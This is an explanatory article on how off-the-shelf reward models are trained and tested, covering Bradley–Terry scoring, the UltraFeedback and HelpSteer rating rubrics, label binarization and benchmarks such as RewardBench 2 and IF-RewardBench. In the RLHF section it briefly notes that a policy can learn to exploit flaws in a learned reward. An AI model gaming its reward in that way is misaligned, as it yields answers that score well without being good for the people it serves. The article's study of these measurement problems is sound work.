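# How off-the-shelf reward models score on helpfulness, honesty and instruction following

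## What a reward model is and how it is tested

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use that number to train a language model towards answers that score well, or to pick the best of several answers it has already written. Companies and research groups have published many reward models that anyone can download. Since 2024, researchers have built a series of benchmarks to measure whether these models give the higher score to the answer that is more helpful, is more truthful or honest, or follows its instructions.

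Reward models are needed because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but most readers will like one better. Choosing between two answers is also much easier than writing a good one. A reward model turns many such choices into a function that can score any new answer.

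### Preference pairs

The underlying data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Typically an annotator sees both answers side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie. Anthropic's early work on its Claude assistant used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs can also come from answers rated one by one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs the top-rated answer with a randomly drawn lower-rated one.

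Many labels now come from language models or programs instead of people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the move to AI labels: human annotation is expensive, and language models now agree closely with human judges. In some domains, a program can label a pair of responses by checking which solution to a maths problem is right, or which poem starts every sentence with the letter g as requested.

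"Chosen" means only that an answer beat the alternative shown next to it, and both may be wrong. Annotators also often disagree, which is why *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for the older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%.

### From pairs to a score

To turn pairs into a scoring function, developers start from a language model and add a small linear layer. The language model processes the prompt and answer together, and the layer maps its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) to a single number. At first that number is arbitrary. Training gives it meaning through a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers A is

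P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) gives the second form, which depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a predicted preference of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

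loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, 0.69 if they are level, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Each pair's influence on that adjustment is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the rejected answer, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect. Developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained 120 reward models under varied settings and found that a second pass sometimes helped.

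This loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Meta's Llama 2 team accounted for this by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before computing the probability. If the margin equals the difference in ratings, a pair rated 5 and 2 needs a score gap of 3 to reach a probability of 50%. Lambert reports that the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk at larger scale. Most published models use only the chosen-or-rejected label.

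The training loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) ran one published reward model over several public preference datasets. In a dataset of recent chatbot comparisons, the chosen answers averaged 17.1 and the rejected ones 12.1. In an older dataset of much shorter answers, the averages were −4.2 and −8.4. On average, the rejected answers in the first dataset scored about 16 points higher than the chosen answers in the second. Some of that difference may reflect quality, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't set a common zero across prompts, so we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

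### Four kinds of scorer

The model described so far, which gives each answer one number, is a scalar classifier. This is the most common design among dedicated reward models, and it takes little compute to run because it doesn't generate text.

Other classifiers have several outputs, called attribute heads, which each score one dimension, such as helpfulness. Developers usually train the heads on ratings of individual answers. The helpfulness head, for example, learns to predict the helpfulness rating, so its scores are on a fixed scale. To produce one overall score, the model has to combine the heads' scores. ArmoRM, a widely used example, does this with a gating layer, which sets the weight of each head according to the prompt.

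A third group consists of ordinary chat models that can double as reward models because of how their developers trained them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. The result still contains an implicit reward, which one recovers by comparing the trained model with the reference model it started from:

reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

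Here β is a constant fixed in training. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared. If training has made answer A four times as probable as before and answer B only twice as probable, A scores higher, even if both are still improbable. Lambert and colleagues could score such models only when the reference model was available. They found the results more variable than those of classifiers, and weaker on the older preference datasets.

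Generative reward models write their assessment as text. Usually the model receives the prompt, two answers and instructions on what to weigh, then writes a short critique and ends with a verdict for A or B. Some developers train models for this, while others prompt a general language model, which is then called an LLM judge. The verdict can also be turned into a numerical reward. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict token "A" as the reward for answer A. Another option is to ask the model to rate one answer at a time. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sampled ten rating digits per answer from each of two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and took the mean.

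A judge's score depends on the prompt as well as on the model. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods on each judge, one in which it picks the best of four answers and one in which it rates each answer separately, and listed the better result. This probably raises the judges' scores a little relative to those of classifiers, which get a single attempt.

### What "off-the-shelf" and "pretrained" mean

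An off-the-shelf reward model is one that someone else has trained and published, and that the user applies without further training. It is also called a pretrained reward model, which can be confusing because in most writing on AI, a pretrained model is a base language model that has learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text but has had no training on preferences. A pretrained *reward* model has gone through that stage and has then also learned from preference pairs or ratings. Its name often includes the language model it was built on. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which the Amazon team used, is the second version of a reward model developed by Skywork, and is built on the eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.

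The language model that a reward model is built on affects its score. Malik and colleagues used the same preference data to train reward models built on different language models. One built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer for 71.6% of maths prompts, compared with 69.9% for one built on a Llama model ten times the size. Qwen models are strong at maths, and this strength evidently carries over to the reward models built on them.

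Cost is the main reason to use an off-the-shelf reward model. Human preference data usually comes from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Published reward models can stay in use for a long time. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) checked downloads in July 2026 for the 27 models they tested, and the two most downloaded dedicated reward models dated from 2024. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that deployed systems often rely on larger and sometimes proprietary reward models, so findings about the published ones may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

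### What the scores are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to respond to requests, then download a reward model or train one on preference pairs. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting version. Chang and colleagues ran this as the last of eight training stages, using the published Skywork model for every reward. Their policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. They put the stage last because a policy can learn to exploit flaws in a learned reward, and a late stage limits the time for this.

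Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The system generates N answers to a prompt, scores them all, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. In rejection sampling, a similar method, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and then train the language model further on the highest-scoring ones.

Reward models are also used to filter training data, where the lack of a common zero across prompts can skew which answers are kept. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall, instead of the best answer to each prompt, selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. This method relies on comparing scores across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not optimize.

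Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters. They took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so best-of-N sampling would have picked the same answers. But when they kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the average human helpfulness rating of those answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The overall level of a prompt's scores therefore seems to carry some information about quality, even in models whose training did not constrain it.

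### The basic test

Each published reward model has its own scale, so comparing their scores gives little help in choosing among them. Trying each candidate in a full training run is slow and expensive. The Amazon team found in its own training experiments that the Skywork model could not reliably score answers to prompts with complex constraints, and had to drop those prompts from the RLHF stage. In principle, a benchmark can reveal such problems less expensively, before training.

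The tester has the reward model score both answers in each of a set of preference pairs, without the labels showing which one was chosen. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score.

Random guessing would score 50% on this test. Lambert and colleagues used it in RewardBench, which they released in 2024 and which became the first widely used benchmark of reward models. To avoid the problem of disagreement among annotators, they favoured pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as working code and the same code with a bug.

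The test needs only an order between two answers, so it works for all four kinds of scorer. A classifier gives two numbers, a DPO-trained model gives two probability ratios, and a judge gives either a verdict or two ratings. The result also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which is why Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare models by accuracy rather than by the size of their score gaps. However, a pair won by a hundredth of a point counts the same as a pair won by ten points, and later benchmarks have added other measures. Accuracy also measures only agreement with whoever or whatever set the labels. A model that does well on pairs labelled for overall quality may not favour honest answers, so testing for that requires pairs labelled for honesty.

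## How helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following are defined and labelled

UltraFeedback, first released in 2023 by researchers at Tsinghua University and several partner institutions, is the best-known public dataset with separate ratings for honesty. It also has ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced all the ratings. Many published reward models were trained on them, usually in a reduced form that only labels responses as chosen or rejected.

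### Building UltraFeedback

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets with the four qualities in mind. For truthfulness, they included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. Another 20,000 prompts came from conversations that chatbot users had shared online. Most of the rest were machine-written instructions and standard language tasks.

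Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to weak early chatbots such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that one family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers and a reward model could not judge quality by style. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle in its system prompt, such as admitting uncertainty or ending the answer with a percentage confidence. This produced 255,864 answers.

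For each of the four axes, GPT-4 then received the prompt, all four answers and a written scale from 1 to 5, and gave each answer a rating and a short rationale. In a separate pass, it received one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The overall score is therefore not a sum or average of the four ratings.

GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes rated its own responses. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models had the highest average ratings on all four axes. They were probably the best models in the pool, but the ratings alone don't show whether GPT-4 also favoured them.

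### The four rubrics

Cui and colleagues print the instruction-following scale as an example. All four scales appear in Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, the documentation of a labelling tool that follows the dataset's prompt template. (Argilla is a company that makes software for labelling data.) In shortened form they are:

| Rating | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
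| 1 | Severely incorrect, even if comprehensive | Irrelevant | Completely hallucinated | Confident and entirely wrong |
| 2 | Partly incorrect, may confuse | Addresses one aspect, poorly | Nearly half hallucinated | Confident with major errors, or unconfident and entirely wrong |
| 3 | Correct and useful | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or deviates slightly | Truthful overall, with a partial misunderstanding | "I don't know"; confident with minor errors; or unconfident with significant mistakes |
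| 4 | Accurate and extensive | Minor deviations | Slight hallucination, main points unaffected | Correct but unconfident |
| 5 | Accurate and in-depth | Meets every requirement | No hallucination | Correct and confident, or precise about its possible mistakes |

A hallucination here is any false or invented content. The truthfulness prompt tells GPT-4 to look for conflicts with established facts, with the user's prompt, and within the answer itself. The instruction-following prompt separates the goal of the task from restrictions such as those on style, format or method.

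On the helpfulness scale, ratings up to 3 depend on correctness, and ratings above 3 depend on how much detail an accurate answer offers. An answer with serious errors should get a 1, even if it is long.

GPT-4 also seems to reward detail when scoring other axes. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D, but does not ask for a long answer. GPT-4 still gave the shortest answer a 3 for instruction following because it "lacks detail", a somewhat longer one a 4 because it "could provide more detail", and the two longest a 5 each.

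### Why a confident error scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 3

Truthfulness concerns the content of an answer. Honesty concerns whether the confidence it expresses fits how correct it is. An invented example makes the difference clearer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Read literally, the scales give:

| Answer | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 1 | 1 |
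| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney." | 1 | 2 |
| "I don't know." | 5 | 3 |
| "Probably Canberra." | 5 | 4 |
| "Canberra." | 5 | 5 |

The first answer gets the lowest honesty rating because it is wrong and gives the reader no warning that it might be. The honesty prompt instructs GPT-4 to treat an answer without hedges as confident, so a bare "Sydney" counts as a confident claim. "I don't know" misleads nobody and contains nothing false, so it gets full marks for truthfulness. But it gives the user no information, and its honesty rating is in the middle of the scale, the same as for a confident answer with small errors.

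The honesty scale measures correctness as well as calibration. A model that admits it doesn't know gets a 3, while one that guesses confidently and happens to be right gets a 5, because GPT-4 rates only the text and can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. A correct answer also loses a point for an unnecessary "probably". Reward models penalize hedging too, and more strongly.

Rating honesty requires knowing the right answer, so Cui and colleagues aimed to assess it mainly on TruthfulQA and the standard language tasks, which come with reference answers. On open-ended prompts, GPT-4 presumably had to rely on its own knowledge, which limits how accurate its honesty ratings there can be.

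### Human ratings in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human annotators and a different set of attributes. The first, from 2023, contains about 37,000 answers, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the answer. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means consistency and clarity. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the answer. Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for.

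These attributes overlap only partly with UltraFeedback's. Correctness covers most of truthfulness but also penalises omissions, so "I don't know" would score badly. No attribute measures whether an answer's confidence is justified, so a reward model with only HelpSteer's attribute heads has no output for honesty. Instruction following also has no attribute of its own and mostly falls under helpfulness.

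Complexity and verbosity describe an answer without grading it. A page of explanation in reply to a yes-or-no question would score high on verbosity, but that doesn't make it a good answer. An unweighted average of the five scores would therefore make little sense, so developers have to choose weights and can give verbosity a negative weight.

HelpSteer2, from 2024, has two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, and at least three people rated every answer. NVIDIA later added direct comparisons of the two answers, including how strong the preference was. HelpSteer3, from 2025, relies mainly on such comparisons, so its main label is again a single verdict, and it also covers code, science and several languages.

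### From four ratings to one label

To use UltraFeedback for Bradley–Terry training, its ratings must be converted into binarized labels, which mark one response in a pair as chosen and the other as rejected. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce different labels for the same pair.

Take two invented answers to the same prompt, with ratings in the order helpfulness, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty. Answer A gets 5, 5, 3, 2. It is thorough and does everything the user asked, but contains some false claims and states them confidently. Answer B gets 3, 4, 5, 5. It is accurate and careful but thin. (A strict rater would not give A a 5 for helpfulness, since that scale requires accuracy. But GPT-4 rates each axis from a separate prompt, so nothing forces the four ratings to be consistent.)

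| Rule | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four axes | 3.75 | 4.25 | B |
| Helpfulness only | 5 | 3 | A |
| Helpfulness and instruction following both at least 4 | Passes | Fails | A |
| Truthfulness and honesty both 5 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | Separate judgment | Separate judgment | Unknown |

The two threshold rules come from *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025), which used them to label individual UltraFeedback answers as correct or incorrect. Only A is correct under one rule, and only B is correct under the other.

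Taking the plain mean is itself a choice of weights. Suppose helpfulness and instruction following share a weight w equally, and truthfulness and honesty share the remaining 1 − w equally. Then A scores 5w + 2.5(1 − w) and B scores 3.5w + 5(1 − w). B wins under the plain mean, where w is 0.5, and A wins when w is above 0.625. The plain mean also counts correctness more than once, because the scales for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty all reward it. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs, and its results also suggest that the labels encode one particular tradeoff between values.

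Binarization discards the reasons for the verdict. A label that puts B above A looks the same as one that puts a flawless answer above a useless one. Someone who used this pair to test whether a reward model prefers the more helpful answer would count the correct choice, A, as an error.

Published versions of UltraFeedback differ on whether they use the mean of the axis ratings or the overall score. Cui and colleagues tried both when they trained UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model that was the strongest open one in their comparison but is now mainly of historical interest. They added the same human-labelled data to both versions and tested them on four sets of human preferences. Average accuracy was 71.0% with the mean and 69.9% with the overall score. Most of that gap comes from one test set, WebGPT, where accuracy was 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate axes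 may give a more precise assessment, or that GPT-4 may have been more consistent because it saw four answers at once when rating the axes and only one when giving the overall score. They changed both things together, so we can't tell which mattered.

The most confusing case is the dataset behind Zephyr, a small chat model from the company Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) write in *Zephyr* that they chose the answer with the "highest mean score". But Argilla traced faulty overall scores into Zephyr's training set, which suggests that the set used the overall score instead. Argilla then made its own version, which uses the average of the four axes, according to Hugging Face's list *preference datasets for dpo*. A later edition keeps all the rejected answers to a prompt instead of one chosen at random.

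Some researchers discard the ratings. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, kept UltraFeedback's prompts and answers but used another preference model, PairRM, to choose between the answers. So a model whose training data includes UltraFeedback may not have learned from the original ratings.

### How strongly the axes overlap

Pairs like A and B, where the answer that scores higher on one axis scores lower on the other, are probably a minority. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction following across UltraFeedback, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of this correlation must be real, since a strong model tends to do better than a weak one at everything. The rubrics increase it where they cover correctness more than once,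 and so does any tendency in GPT-4 to raise an answer's scores on every axis because it is impressive on one.

People's ratings show a similar pattern. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) rated chatbots on several attributes, and their ratings for fluency, factuality and helpfulness were strongly related. The analysis averaged each participant's ratings before comparing the attributes, so some of the relationship may come from people who give high marks to everything.

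When the axes overlap, it is hard to tell what a reward model has learned. If the more truthful answer usually also follows instructions better, a model that tracks only one of these qualities will still get most labels right. Few pairs have one answer that is more truthful and another that follows instructions better, so training does little to correct the model.

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built several training sets from UltraFeedback in which the correlation between truthfulness and instruction following ranged from 0 to 0.9. They labelled every pair using a quality score equal to one quarter of an answer's truthfulness rating plus three quarters of its instruction-following rating. The reward models were trained on the texts and labels, but not the ratings. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs with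 a negative correlation, in which more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well.

On test pairs of the same kind as the training data, accuracy barely depended on the correlation in training. It was 69.3% at a correlation of 0 and 67.8% at 0.6, which is close to the correlation in UltraFeedback. On the reversed pairs, accuracy was 64.5% at 0, 59.7% at 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. Part of the gap comes from the change of test data, since accuracy was nearly five points lower on the reversed pairs even without correlation in training. But the gap grew to about eight points at 0.6 and ten at 0.9. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training data would have missed nearly all of the gap.

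Some methods use the overlap between attributes. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a head for overall preference and several attribute heads on top of one shared network. Its theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference, because better answers tend to be better in several respects. That is reasonable if the aim is one good overall score, but the same correlation makes it harder to measure honesty separately.

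The axes still carry some separate information. In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model on UltraFeedback's helpfulness and honesty ratings as separate targets, so that users could request a high rating on either one with a marker in the prompt. With the helpfulness marker, the model averaged 7.11 out of 10 on a test of helpfulness and 8.30 on a test of honesty. With the honesty marker, its helpfulness score was lower, at 6.22, and its honesty score was slightly higher, at 8.66. The honesty test was a hallucination benchmark, so it is closer to a test of what UltraFeedback calls truthfulness.

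### Labelling errors, disagreement and the case for AI labels

The best-documented error in UltraFeedback concerns the overall score. Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by score and found some with the maximum of 10 whose written critiques were highly negative. They traced the problem to roughly 2,000 examples. That is less than 1% of all the answers, but an answer with a false 10 will nearly always become the chosen one, so the errors affect a larger share of the chosen answers. The axis ratings come from a different pass, so Argilla switched to them.

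A second problem is that UltraFeedback includes the questions from TruthfulQA, a common benchmark for truthfulness. Cui and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with three other test sets and advised users to check for further overlap. Argilla's cleaned version leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts. Training on earlier versions may have exposed models to the questions, so their TruthfulQA scores could be too high.

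To test how well GPT-4's judgments match people's, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so that random agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 can stand in for a person about as well as another person can. But the students judged only which answer was better overall, so the experiment did not directly test whether GPT-4's separate ratings, including those for honesty, match human judgments.

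GPT-4 and the students agreed less on reasoning tasks such as maths, code and logic, where GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses than the students. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were closer to the students' verdicts. A rater who misjudges whether an answer is correct will also misjudge its truthfulness and honesty.

Human labels also have weaknesses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* found that people perceived longer answers as more factual, while information density had almost no relationship with perceived factuality. People also tended to perceive answers with lists and headings as more helpful. The associations were small, at most 0.16 for length and factuality, but they resemble GPT-4's tendency to give credit for detail, so using human annotators would not necessarily remove that bias.

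AI labels are cheap and predict human preferences fairly well. A version of UltraRM trained only on UltraFeedback averaged 66.8% on the four human-labelled test sets, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four. Lambert and colleagues regard 60 to 70% as the ceiling for such sets.

Cui and colleagues also used UltraRM to pick the best of 16 answers from a chat model, which raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. GPT-4 was the judge, so the result partly shows that a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences picks answers GPT-4 prefers. As a partial check, human judges rated a different set of comparisons across three benchmarks. They gave the team's models an average win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% from GPT-4 as judge. But the human figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on one benchmark and nearly 15 points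 lower on another.

Labels of this quality can be good enough for training a general reward model, because random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs, but systematic errors do not. If GPT-4 scores more detailed responses higher on every axis, a reward model can learn to prefer detail whichever axis its developers choose, and that preference will count as correct on test pairs labelled by the same source.

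## How benchmarks turn reward scores into results

A reward model benchmark needs prompts, answers with trustworthy labels, and a rule for turning the model's scores into a result. All three affect which models rank highest. One example is RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025 as a harder successor to RewardBench and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

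### Prompts and wrong answers in RewardBench 2

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. The team started with about 3,000 prompts and narrowed them down by hand. Outside the Ties domain, every prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | How the team checked the labels |
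|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint, then people checked the answers |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a refusal is right | Written rubrics, then a check by hand |
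| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, but not every answer |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are right | By hand |

Some of the wrong answers in the Factuality domain are mistakes that language models made on their own. The team produced others with a system prompt telling the model to include subtle errors. One rejected answer, to a question about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The two models disagreed on around 30% of the sets, and the team discarded those. A "correct" answer is therefore one that both models agreed on, with spot checks by people, so the label will be wrong if both models share a misconception.

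For the Focus domain, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts served as the rejected answers to the originals. One user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. They may be well written, so a reward model has to detect that they don't answer the question.

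In Precise Instruction Following, an answer that meets the constraint may be worse in other ways. The team therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints that ruin almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, which describes a rival benchmark based partly on votes by chatbot users, objects to building tests from LLM judges' labels or deliberately altered answers. Altered answers may not resemble those a reward model scores during RLHF. Malik and colleagues found some support for this concern, as reward models had more trouble spotting natural errors than induced ones. But scores on the different mixtures correlated above 0.85, so the choice had only a limited effect on how models compared. Malik and colleagues also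 point out that user votes are subjective. That seems a good reason to prefer their approach for testing factual accuracy, since users may well vote for an answer that is fluent but wrong.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A test with answers from only one model would give related reward models an advantage, so the team used answers from 20 models.

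### Pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy

The original RewardBench uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, for which chance is 50%. Five of the six domains in RewardBench 2 use best-of-4 accuracy instead:

best-of-4 accuracy = prompts on which the correct answer outscores all three wrong ones / all prompts

Here a random scorer gets 25%, because each of the four answers is equally likely to come first.

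Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a score of 1.2 and the three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.5. It scores the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones, so its pairwise accuracy on this prompt is 67%. Under best-of-4, the prompt counts as a failure because a wrong answer has the highest score. In best-of-N sampling, the user would see that wrong answer.

Best-of-4 accuracy can never exceed pairwise accuracy on the same answers, and it can be much lower. With three pairs per prompt, a model that gets 90% of pairs right makes an average of 0.3 errors per prompt. If every error falls on a different prompt, 30% of prompts fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. If the errors fall three to a prompt, only 10% of prompts fail and best-of-4 accuracy is 90%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The change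 of metric probably explains part of that drop, and harder prompts the rest.

The two metrics also have different chance levels, so the same percentage means different things. A best-of-4 accuracy of 66% is 55% of the way from chance (25%) to a perfect score, while a pairwise accuracy of 66% is only 32% of the way, because chance is 50%. Scores can also fall below chance, which means a model consistently scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped labels as a control, and one scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2.

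LLM judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. If the correct answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Breaking ties at random would give the same score on average, so a judge that gives every answer a 7 scores 25%. These fractions make up about 2% of the entries in a Stanford collection of results from 188 models on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

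### The Ties domain and the overall average

The instruction "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, so best-of-4 scoring doesn't fit. For such prompts, the Ties domain combines two criteria in a weighted score:

1. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one.
2. The gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model scores red 2.1, green 1.9, blue 1.7 and brown 0.9. The three correct answers span 0.4 points, and the lowest is 0.8 above brown, so the model meets both criteria. If brown scored 1.5, the model would meet only the first criterion. In RLHF, it would then reward a policy more for switching from blue to red than for switching from brown to blue.

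A random scorer's chance of meeting the first criterion depends on how many answers there are. It is one in four with three correct answers and one wrong one, and one in 120 with seven correct and three wrong.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in a small domain counts for more. One Precise Instruction Following prompt has about three times the weight of a Focus prompt, and a Ties prompt has nearly five times. The top model in the results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1. If every prompt counted equally, it would score 88.7.

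Models with similar averages can also differ widely in a single domain. PGRM, a reward model from Databricks, averages 80.0, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averages 79.5. In the Math domain, Gemini scores 89.8% and PGRM 74.0%. For anyone who needs a reward model for one purpose, the relevant domain score is a better first guide than the average.

### Ranking several answers with Kendall's tau-b

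Best-of-4 accuracy ignores how a model ranks the three wrong answers. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IF-RewardBench* that training needs this information. In many RLHF methods, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward relative to the others determines how training changes the policy. A reward model that picks the best answer but ranks the other three in reverse order would get a perfect best-of-4 score while giving misleading rewards for those three.

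Their benchmark tests instruction following with 842 instructions and about seven answers to each. Human annotators marked which constraints each answer meets. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets, plus at least one more. If a user asks for a formal letter of under 100 words, a formal letter of 90 words ranks above a casual one of 90 words. But a formal letter of 150 words and a casual one of 90 words each break a different constraint, so the benchmark doesn't rank either above the other.

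To compare a model's ranking with the human one, Wen and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + S) × (C + D + L))

C is the number of pairs in the right order, and D is the number in the wrong order. S is the number of pairs tied only in the model's scores, and L is the number tied only in the labels. The result ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and random rankings average 0.

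Without ties, the formula reduces to (C − D) / (C + D), and the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, has an average tau-b of 0.133 on this benchmark. If there are no ties, it orders about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ties lower tau-b, but by less than errors do. Suppose a judge orders five of ten pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and ties the other three. Its tau-b is 3 / √(10 × 7), or 0.36. If it had ordered those three pairs incorrectly too, its tau-b would be 0.

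### F1 for checking constraints

Wen and colleagues also give judges one answer at a time with a checklist of constraints, and ask whether the answer follows each one. Accuracy would be a misleading measure because answers in the benchmark follow 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as followed would be right 74.6% of the time without finding any violations.

The benchmark therefore reports F1, once for followed constraints and once for violated ones. For violations, precision is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that the judge detects.

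F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer set contains 25 violations. A judge reports 20, of which 15 are real. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 for violations is 0.67.

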